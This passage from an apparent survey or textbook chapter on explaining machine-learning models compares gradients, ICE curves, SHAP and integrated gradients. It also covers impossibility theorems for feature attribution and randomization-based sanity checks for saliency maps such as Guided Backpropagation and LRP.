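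Other models compute separate attention over the image patches for each word of the text. Weighting this attention by its gradients gives a map for each word. Wall and colleagues did this for BLIP, a model that predicts whether a caption fits a picture, and found that the highlighted regions changed considerably with both the word and the layer. A map for the word "dog" reflects the match between picture and caption, so it can differ from a classifier's map for the class "dog" even when both models are correct.

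## What slopes, attribution scores and repeated queries reveal about the same model

Explanation tools often seem to disagree about a model because they measure different things. We can compare them by asking what happens to the output if a particular feature changes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know this about income, and a hospital wants to know it about the mark in the corner of an X-ray.

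### The gradient as one point on an ICE curve

For a data point $x$ with $d$ features, the ICE curve for feature $j$ is the following function of that feature's value $t$:

$$ICE_j(t) = f(x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1},\, t,\, x_{j+1}, \ldots, x_d)$$

Entry $j$ of the gradient is the slope of this curve at the feature's present value:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{ICE_j(x_j + h) - ICE_j(x_j)}{h}$$

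The curve therefore contains the gradient entry and also shows what happens further away. The slope alone does not determine the curve, but the gradient takes far less computation.

People often use a slope to estimate the effect of a step that is much too large for it, such as ten extra years of age. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends replacing derivatives with forward marginal effects. A forward marginal effect is the difference between two points on the ICE curve, $ICE_j(x_j + h) - ICE_j(x_j)$. It gives the exact change in the prediction for the chosen step, and it also works for decision trees, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The analyst has to choose the step, and *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) suggests one that means something to the user, such as a kilogram of body weight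 instead of a gram. Small steps also keep the altered input close to real data, while a full ICE curve may include inputs far from it.

Neither the gradient nor a set of ICE curves shows what happens when two features change together. For the model $x_1 x_2$ at the point (0, 0), both slopes are zero and both curves are flat, but raising both features to 1 raises the output to 1. A forward marginal effect can measure this joint change because it is a single number no matter how many features change.

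### A tent-shaped model

The following model has one feature. Its output rises to a peak at $x = 1$ and then falls:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

At $x = 1.5$ the output is 0.5 and the gradient is −1, so raising $x$ slightly lowers the output. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 averages the slopes on the way from 0 to 1.5. The slope is +1 for the first two thirds of the path and −1 for the last third, so the attribution is

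$$1.5 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-1)\right) = 1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$$

The attribution is positive even though the output falls as $x$ rises. Someone who took +0.5 to mean that increasing $x$ increases the output might raise $x$ to 2, and the output would drop to 0.

SHAP also gives +0.5 if its only reference input is 0, and so does an occlusion test that replaces $x$ with 0. With a single feature, all three methods compute $f(1.5) - f(0)$.

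A zero attribution can also mislead. At $x = 2$ the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, so integrated gradients gives 0. But lowering $x$ to 1.5 raises the output by 0.5.

The gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes in $x$, but not large ones. A slope of −1 at $x = 1.5$ suggests that lowering $x$ by 1 would raise the output by 1. But the output is 0.5 at both $x = 1.5$ and $x = 0.5$, because the function peaks between them. The ICE curve is the tent itself, so it shows where the output peaks and how it falls on either side.

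The forward marginal effect of that step is zero, which could suggest that $x$ doesn't matter. To guard against this, Scholbeck and colleagues pair each effect with a *non-linearity measure*. It equals 1 if the output follows a straight line between the two points, 0 if the line fits no better than the average output along the way, and less than 0 if it fits worse. For the step from 1.5 to 0.5 it is −3, which shows that the output is far from linear between those points.

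Averaging can also cancel out slopes while preserving the shape of the curve. If the dataset has two points, at 0.5 and 1.5, the model's gradients there are +1 and −1, which average to zero, but the PDP is still the tent.

### Attribution as a hypothesis test

The tent is an invented function, and a trained network might behave more simply. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study how far the problem extends in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test, in which a user sees only the attribution of feature $j$ and has to choose between two statements about how the model behaves when that feature changes by at most $\delta$.

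A user seeking *recourse*, a change that would give a person a better decision, has to tell whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature. A user looking for a spurious cue, such as a watermark on a photograph, has to tell whether the output depends on the feature at all. Here the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant near $x$, and one possible rule is to reject it whenever the attribution's absolute value exceeds 0.1.

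The *specificity* of such a rule is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. The two always add up to 1 for random guessing. For example, a user who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline inputs:

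$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

It is *linear* if, for a model that adds up separate functions $f_j(x_j)$ of each feature, it gives feature $j$ the same attribution that it would give for $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For every method that has them, and every rule for reading its output,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Here, specificity and sensitivity are the values the rule can guarantee for every model in the class. The best guarantee is therefore no better than random guessing.

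The theorem assumes that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of $x$, so that the model can change there without changing near $x$.

The proof builds models whose attributions and local behaviour have nothing to do with each other. Three simple models show the idea, again at $x = 1.5$ with baseline 0:

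| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Attribution | Slope at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1/3 |
| $\min(x, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The prediction and the attribution are the same in every row, but the output rises in one model, stays level in another and falls in the third. The attribution can also change while the function near the input stays the same. If the tent is unchanged between 1.2 and 1.8, but the function bends to the left of that range so that its output at 0 is 3, the attribution at 1.5 becomes −2.5. So any rule that is right about one model is wrong about another that is just as simple.

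### How ordinary networks did

A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, and training might never produce that model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks repeatedly on real datasets. For each network, they computed SHAP values and integrated gradients, then compared what a user would conclude from these attributions with how the network's output changed. For example, they tested the recourse task on a wine-quality dataset and the spurious-cue task on CIFAR-10.

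Sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1. Some rules were right more than half the time, but so is always guessing the more common answer. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, a user who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attribution. The attributions did not improve on such guesses. This is the more worrying result for practitioners because the networks were ordinary ones trained to high accuracy.

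### Exceptions for small changes and simple models

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because a gradient is not complete, meaning that its entries do not add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. For a small enough change, a non-zero slope correctly shows whether the output rises or falls. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves this and shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for such small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM either, since they are not complete in general, but this is not evidence that they do better.

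Linear models are another exception, because their slopes are the same everywhere. Even there, an attribution can have the opposite sign to the slope. If SHAP assigns +0.2 to an income $10,000 above average in a linear loan model, it assigns −0.2 to an income $10,000 below average, yet the same raise would help both applicants equally. Dividing the attribution by the income minus the average income recovers the slope.

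Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study models that fall between linear and unrestricted. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions at other points that the prediction at $x$ alone does not rule out. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have a given slope at one point and any values at other points. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative when the user also knows that the model is simple, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that its trees are shallow.

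Ordinary calculus shows how a limit on curvature helps. Suppose an applicant's score has a slope of 0.02 per thousand dollars of income and that the slope itself changes by at most 0.001 for each further thousand. For a raise of $h$ thousand dollars, the change in score must lie within

$$0.02\,h \pm \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001\,h^2$$

A raise of 10,000 dollars increases the score by between 0.15 and 0.25, so the gradient correctly shows the direction of the change. A raise of 100,000 dollars could change the score by anything from −3 to +7, so the gradient no longer shows whether it would rise or fall. An explanation that stated how large a change its slopes cover would be far more useful than a list of slopes alone. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave image classifiers to future work. They think uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging or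 exploring data, but object to them in legal settings, where people need to rely on the explanations.

### Querying the model directly

To test whether a network responds to a watermark, a user can change the watermark and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this approach can succeed where complete and linear attributions fail. The user draws $n$ random values of the feature within the neighbourhood, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if any output differs from the original.

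If the model really is constant there, no output differs, so the specificity is 1. If the model varies, each query has some probability $p$ of exposing the variation, and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, 22 queries are enough for a sensitivity of 90%. The probability $p$ is smaller when the model can have very steep slopes, because the output can then jump up and come back down between two queried values. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on steepness, much as one based on a gradient requires a limit on curvature. With $p = 0.0001$, the same sensitivity takes about 23,000 queries, which is feasible for one feature of a small model but not for every pixel of a photograph.

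An ICE curve is a set of such queries on a regular grid. The advantage over SHAP comes from choosing inputs that address the user's question and keeping each output instead of combining them all into one score. Kernel SHAP also runs the model many times, so the number of queries does not explain the advantage.

### Attributions as advice

A rejected applicant may want to know more than the direction of a small change. A useful explanation points to changes the applicant can manage that would lead to a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if it points toward a change no larger than $\delta$ that improves the outcome by a required amount $\tau$, whenever such a change exists. They call it *robust* if a small change in the input never makes the attribution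 jump, so that similar applicants get similar advice. They prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

The model $f(x) = x^2$ is enough to show why. Suppose a person can move $x$ by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left works for everyone with $x \le 0.25$, since

$$(x - 1)^2 - x^2 = 1 - 2x \ge 0.5$$

By symmetry, moving right works for everyone with $x \ge -0.25$. The attribution must be negative for people below −0.25, who can only succeed by moving left, and positive for people above 0.25, who can only succeed by moving right. If it changes continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of zero indicates neither direction. SmoothGrad gives exactly $2x$ for this model, which is zero at $x = 0$.

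Attribution maps can also fail to show how to change a rejected picture so that it is accepted. Van Erven had repeatedly tried to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, without finding out why the system rejected it. Fokkema and colleagues built an imaginary checker that accepts a portrait only if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected portrait, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were zero at every pixel. SHAP gave all pixels a barely visible negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Darkening the background would have helped, but none of these maps would have, because changing every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

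When recourse and robustness conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first, because stable advice is useless if following it doesn't help. The conflict disappears for linear classifiers, and more generally whenever every rejected input has a single nearest accepted one. Giving people all the directions that work, instead of just one, also avoids the conflict. An ICE curve does this for a single feature. The curve of $x^2$, for example, rises on both sides of $x = 0$, and it changes only gradually from one person to the next.

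### Ranking correlated features

Many reports reduce attributions to a ranking of features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously agree with the attribution scores of every model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order.

Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Training involves random choices, so one run may produce a model in which income has the higher SHAP score, and the next may produce an equally accurate model in which the debt-to-income ratio has the higher score. A fixed ranking has to put one of the two first, so it is wrong about one of the models. The researchers checked their four-line proof with the proof assistant Lean.

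When two features are equally useful for prediction, their order can differ between half of all pairs of retrained models. Caraker and colleagues measured 48% for one such pair in a breast cancer dataset, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. How much the two features' scores differ depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree uses gets a higher score, and their formula for the ratio between the two scores is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. This predicts a ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but they measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. In random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

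The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the SHAP scores, and report a tie when the difference between two features is within the noise. This brought the rate of reversals below 1%. However, the average describes what models of this kind tend to use, and the particular model that rejected an applicant may rely mostly on income even if the average shows a tie.

Caraker and colleagues say they are not criticising SHAP, because the scores can change from model to model and still be correct for each one. Their theorem also takes the scores as given, so it can't show whether a single score describes its model well.

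### The case for SHAP and integrated gradients

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the +0.5 for the tent is the right answer to a different question. The method was designed to divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input features. The tent's output is 0.5 higher at 1.5 than at 0, and $x$ is the only feature that could be responsible. An insurer that has to explain why a customer's premium is 300 dollars above average needs amounts that add up to 300 dollars, and a list of slopes would not provide them.

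In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly hold that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the choices behind it, such as the reference input, the path from there to the actual input, and the way the method fills in missing features. They offer a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. A reader who knows that the baseline was 0 is less likely to mistake +0.5 for a slope, but the attribution still doesn't predict what a change in the input would do.

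Molnar defends imperfect tools more broadly in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in his newsletter Mindful Modeler. He compares them to a toaster that once gave him a shock when he touched the heating element with a spoon, and argues that one harmful case doesn't make a tool useless. When he plots the SHAP values of many data points against a feature's values for a linear regression, the points form a line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. For a model that adds up a curve for each feature, the points fall on those curves.

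This works for the tent too. With baseline 0, the SHAP value at any $x$ is $f(x) - f(0) = f(x)$, so a plot of SHAP values for points between 0 and 2 traces the whole tent, including the fall beyond the peak. A single value is misleading when read in isolation. But such a plot is another way of querying the model at many inputs, and where features interact, the points scatter and the plot is harder to read, as Molnar acknowledges. He also reports that different tools have usually given him a coherent picture of a model, but he calls this evidence anecdotal and thinks it is hardly feasible to establish whether the tools do more good than harm overall.

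Some critics want to repair SHAP instead of abandoning it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models, including ones with continuous inputs and outputs, for which exact SHAP scores give a misleading picture of which features matter. Better estimates would not fix this, because the fault is in how SHAP scores are defined. *The Explanation Game* (2025) accepts that SHAP can give no importance to a critical feature, but argues for keeping Shapley values under a new definition because the proposed alternatives can also give unsatisfactory results.

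### The tools side by side

For a model with a few features, querying the model directly shows what a change would do better than any attribution does. Photographs have too many pixels for that, so analysts can use a gradient map or Grad-CAM, which take little compute, to pick out a few regions and then alter those regions to see whether the output changes. Regions that the map missed stay unchecked. In the table, $n$ is the number of rows in the dataset, $K$ the number of values tried for a feature, and $d$ the number of features.

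| Tool | Access | Question it answers | Range covered | Cost | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Predictions | How does the average prediction change with this feature? | All chosen values, averaged over the data | $n \times K$ predictions per feature | Tables with weakly correlated features |
| ICE plot | Predictions | How does the prediction for this data point change with this feature? | All chosen values, one curve per point | $K$ predictions per point and feature | Tables; whole-image properties such as brightness |
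| Gradient map | Gradients at the input | Which inputs would change the score fastest if altered slightly? | Immediate surroundings of the input | One forward and one backward pass | Images; tables with a differentiable model |
| Grad-CAM | One layer's feature maps and gradients | Which regions contain patterns that raise the class score? | The present activations and their slopes | One forward and part of a backward pass | Images, ideally with a network that ends in global average pooling |
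| Occlusion | Predictions | How much does the output change if a patch covers this region? | One jump, from the real region to the patch | One prediction per patch position | Images |
| SHAP | Predictions, or internals for the faster versions | How much did each feature add to the gap between this prediction and the average? | From the reference data to the input, condensed into one number per feature | Up to $2^d$ sets of features if exact; fewer with sampling | Tables; images divided into patches |

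## Tests that randomize the network or its training labels

A heat map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Researchers can check this without knowing what the correct map looks like by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, drawing the map again and comparing the two. If the map of an X-ray stays the same when every weight in the classifier is random, the map contains no information about what the classifier learned.

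Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One randomizes the weights of a trained network, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels.

### How the two tests work

The weight test usually starts at the output layer and works down toward the input. The researchers replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and drew a new map. They then randomized the next layer as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. Besides Inception, they tested small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

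For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize each image's label, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

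They used several measures of similarity. One was the rank correlation between the pixel values of the two maps. They computed it once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the maps $A$ and $B$ window by window:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

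Here $m$ is a window's average, $v$ its variance, and $\text{cov}(A, B)$ the covariance between the two maps. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the fractions stable. For 50 ImageNet photographs, the average similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so a high score indicates that two maps have something in common.

### Results for each method

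Plain gradient maps passed both tests, changing when the researchers randomized the weights and when they shuffled the training labels. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially with shuffled labels.

Grad-CAM also passed. Its maps changed with the weights, and they broke up into more disconnected patches in networks trained on shuffled labels. In the Inception experiment, however, its SSIM stayed as high as that of the methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are very smooth, so most of the 5-by-5-pixel windows are nearly flat. In those windows the variances and the covariance are much smaller than $k_2$, so the second fraction in the SSIM formula is close to 1 whatever the maps show.

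Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps at any stage, in any network. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, they found that the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to an analyst.

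A software error exaggerated part of this result. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, even where Grad-CAM was zero and Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the two, should have been blank. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed that a bug had kept both methods' maps from changing while the early layers were randomized. In their own experiments, randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 did not change the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Backpropagation therefore does fail the test for the later layers, but the original claim that the maps are independent of all the weights is too strong.

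With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible in the maps after the researchers had randomized many blocks of Inception. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization also stayed high when they used absolute values. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become random.

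### Why the outline remains

Both of these methods multiply a slope by the input, or by the input minus a baseline. The input does not change when the weights do. Consider four pixels of a digit image, two from the black background and two from the white stroke:

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope, trained | Slope, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
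| Background 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Stroke 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

The slopes are unrelated, but both products are zero on the background and large on the stroke. The rank correlation between the products is 0.78 with absolute values and −1 with signs. If the random slopes had the opposite signs, which is equally likely, the signed correlation would be +1, so its average over many random networks is zero. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random vectors and also found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially in images that are mostly black.

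The linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows the effect in its simplest form. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so integrated gradients gives

$$IG(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the weights are random, the gradient map is pure noise, while integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a noisy copy of the picture. The formula in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* contains an additional factor of one half, which is a slip, since the attributions would then add up to only half the change in the score. The slip makes no difference to the test, because halving every attribution does not change how a map looks.

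Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication. Integrated gradients maps for an Inception network then looked random from about the third stage of the weight test, and their SSIM was roughly half as high. But without the multiplication, the attributions no longer add up to the difference in output from the baseline, and that property is the main reason to use integrated gradients.

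They also tried the test on text, using BERT, a language model they had further trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Integrated gradients passed with or without the multiplication. After randomization, the typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. BERT represents each word or piece of a word by a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions across each list to get one score per word. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in that sum, and the lists have no visible outline that could survive randomization. These experiments were small, with ten random trials per layer and averages over ten examples, but they show that a method's result on photographs need not carry over to other data.

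Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the attributions' signs. An analyst can therefore see more of the change by drawing positive and negative values in different colours. Adebayo and colleagues also used separate colours, but the bird was still recognizable.

### The comparison with edge detectors

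An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no trained model, so it can't explain one. Yet Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A bird's edges also tend to lie where people expect the evidence for "bird" to be, so someone who sees them highlighted may take this as confirmation that the network works properly.

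To see where the edges come from, the researchers analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and a final step that adds up all the outputs. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \text{ near } p} w_{pq}\, a_q$$

The sum runs over the nine ReLUs $q$ that receive input from pixel $p$. The filter weight between $p$ and $q$ is $w_{pq}$, and $a_q$ is 1 if ReLU $q$ is active and 0 otherwise. In an evenly coloured region, all the neighbouring ReLUs are in the same state, so the slope is the same throughout. Near an edge, only some are active, so the slope differs and the edge shows up in the map.

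A one-dimensional version uses a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The only positive output is at the step in the middle. If we count the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, the gradient is −1 at the third pixel, +1 at the fourth, and 0 elsewhere, so the map marks the edge exactly.

But the map is also correct, because this network measures only upward steps in brightness. Two of the paper's reviewers raised similar objections. One pointed out that a network with a single convolutional layer is a combination of edge detection and pooling, and the other that trained networks do process edges and shapes. Resemblance to an edge detector is therefore weak evidence against a method. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its maps do not change when the later layers do. Sixt and colleagues add that ImageNet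 networks probably rely most on something other than edges, citing an experiment in which networks classified a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's texture as an elephant.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when the network's weights are random. Their basic case is a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer.

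Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a random filter. On the forward pass, the ReLU is active only if the filter matches the patch to some degree, meaning that $w \cdot y > 0$. About half the filters do. Each of them looks like noise, but they all lean slightly towards the patch, and their average points in exactly its direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid w \cdot y > 0] = c\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

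Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. For a two-pixel patch with values 3 and 4, and $c = 1$, the average of the active filters is about (0.48, 0.64), which is proportional to the patch.

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. In an ordinary gradient, these signals are as likely to be negative as positive, so the filters' shared resemblance to the patch cancels out and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the sum is close to the average of the active filters and therefore to the patch. Any set of random positive multipliers gives nearly the same sum, so the class makes no difference.

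Each filter covers a small patch with few pixels, so a moderate number of filters is enough for a good average. In an experiment on networks with random weights, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

Trained filters, unlike random ones, don't respond to every kind of patch, so featureless background drops out of the Guided Backpropagation map and the object remains. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but randomized the fully connected layers, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. The map therefore depends mostly on the learned weights of the convolutional layers, which don't decide between the classes on their own.

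The same researchers also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed significantly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

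### Passing back only positive values

Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are among the methods that alter the backward pass. LRP divides a class score among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. One common LRP rule counts only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues tested this rule and other modified forms of backpropagation on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Most of these methods produced maps that did not depend on the later layers.

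The cause is a property of matrices. At each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose two layers of units have two units each and the matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The signal starts as (1, 0) to explain class 1 and (0, 1) to explain class 2. After one layer, the signals are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), which are still easy to tell apart. After three more layers with the same matrix, they are about (0.433, 0.567) and (0.425, 0.575), so the two classes have practically the same map.

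Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens with different matrices too, under conditions that ordinary fully connected layers meet. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in one direction, so whatever enters at the top can only change the overall brightness of the map. Rescaling for display removes even that. Negative entries prevent the convergence. For example, the matrix

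$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns every signal by 45 degrees, so two signals at right angles remain at right angles after any number of layers.

To measure the effect in real networks, the researchers sent two random signals backward from the last layer and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer, where 1 means the same direction. For most of the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99 as the signals moved toward the input. The positive-only rule typically raised it above 0.999999, even in the six-layer network. In VGG-16, this rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

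DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input instead of slopes, was the exception. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, as their theory predicted. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do not have this convergence problem because they use true gradients, and occlusion avoids it because it uses no backward pass.

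Researchers had already noticed that some LRP maps hardly differ between classes, and had proposed remedies such as subtracting the map of the other classes. Sixt and colleagues found that these remedies change the map's coarse brightness but don't affect the convergence in the lower layers. They suggest that the problem attracted little attention because most test images contain only one object, and because users can always attribute an odd map to the network. They add that it may do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and a map of low-level features may be enough.

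### Whether the task decides the result

An MNIST image shows a single digit on a black background. A correct saliency map of a trained classifier should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond only to the digit because the background is empty. The two maps can then be similar even if the saliency method depends on the network's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the same may be true of ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

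They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. To measure the effect of training itself, they propose averaging over several tasks $t$ to which the image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M_t)$ is the map for the network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for the random network. The original test is the case with only one natural task.

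Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from an outline of everything in the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because in the paper's examples their maps highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from those of a random network.

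*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the weight test shows that, for some combinations of network and task, the architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation, but not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

This is a good objection to rejecting Guided Backpropagation outright, but it doesn't refute the theory. Networks trained on different tasks learn different convolutional filters, and Nie and colleagues had found that the maps depend on those filters. The maps can therefore differ between a network that detects circles and one that detects digits, and still be nearly the same for every class within VGG-16. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also comes mostly from looking at example maps, on tasks built to make the difference obvious. They take their result as a sign that the test may be so easy that it can't separate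 good methods from bad ones.

### Noisy maps and strong activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test ranks methods differently from a test that alters the image. They replaced the 30 most highlighted regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the weight test. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two explanations for the difference are mathematical and can be judged independently of who proposed them.

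One is that the similarity measures reward noise. Suppose a method's map consists of a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 9, and that randomizing the network changes the noise completely but the signal not at all. The covariance between the two maps is 1 and each has a variance of 10. Ignoring the constant, the second fraction in the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{10 + 10} = 0.1$$

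A method that produced the same signal without noise would have a similarity of 1. The noisy method looks far more sensitive to the weights, although its signal is just as insensitive to them. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the two maps aren't negatively related, maps of pure unrelated noise get the best possible score. The same holds for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, gradient methods have an advantage in the test that is unrelated to whether their explanations are correct.

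The other explanation concerns the order of randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, then no upper layers can make the network respond to it, whether their weights are learned or random. A correct map leaves the lake dark in both cases. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Let two equally large groups of units feed into the next layer, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most

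$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

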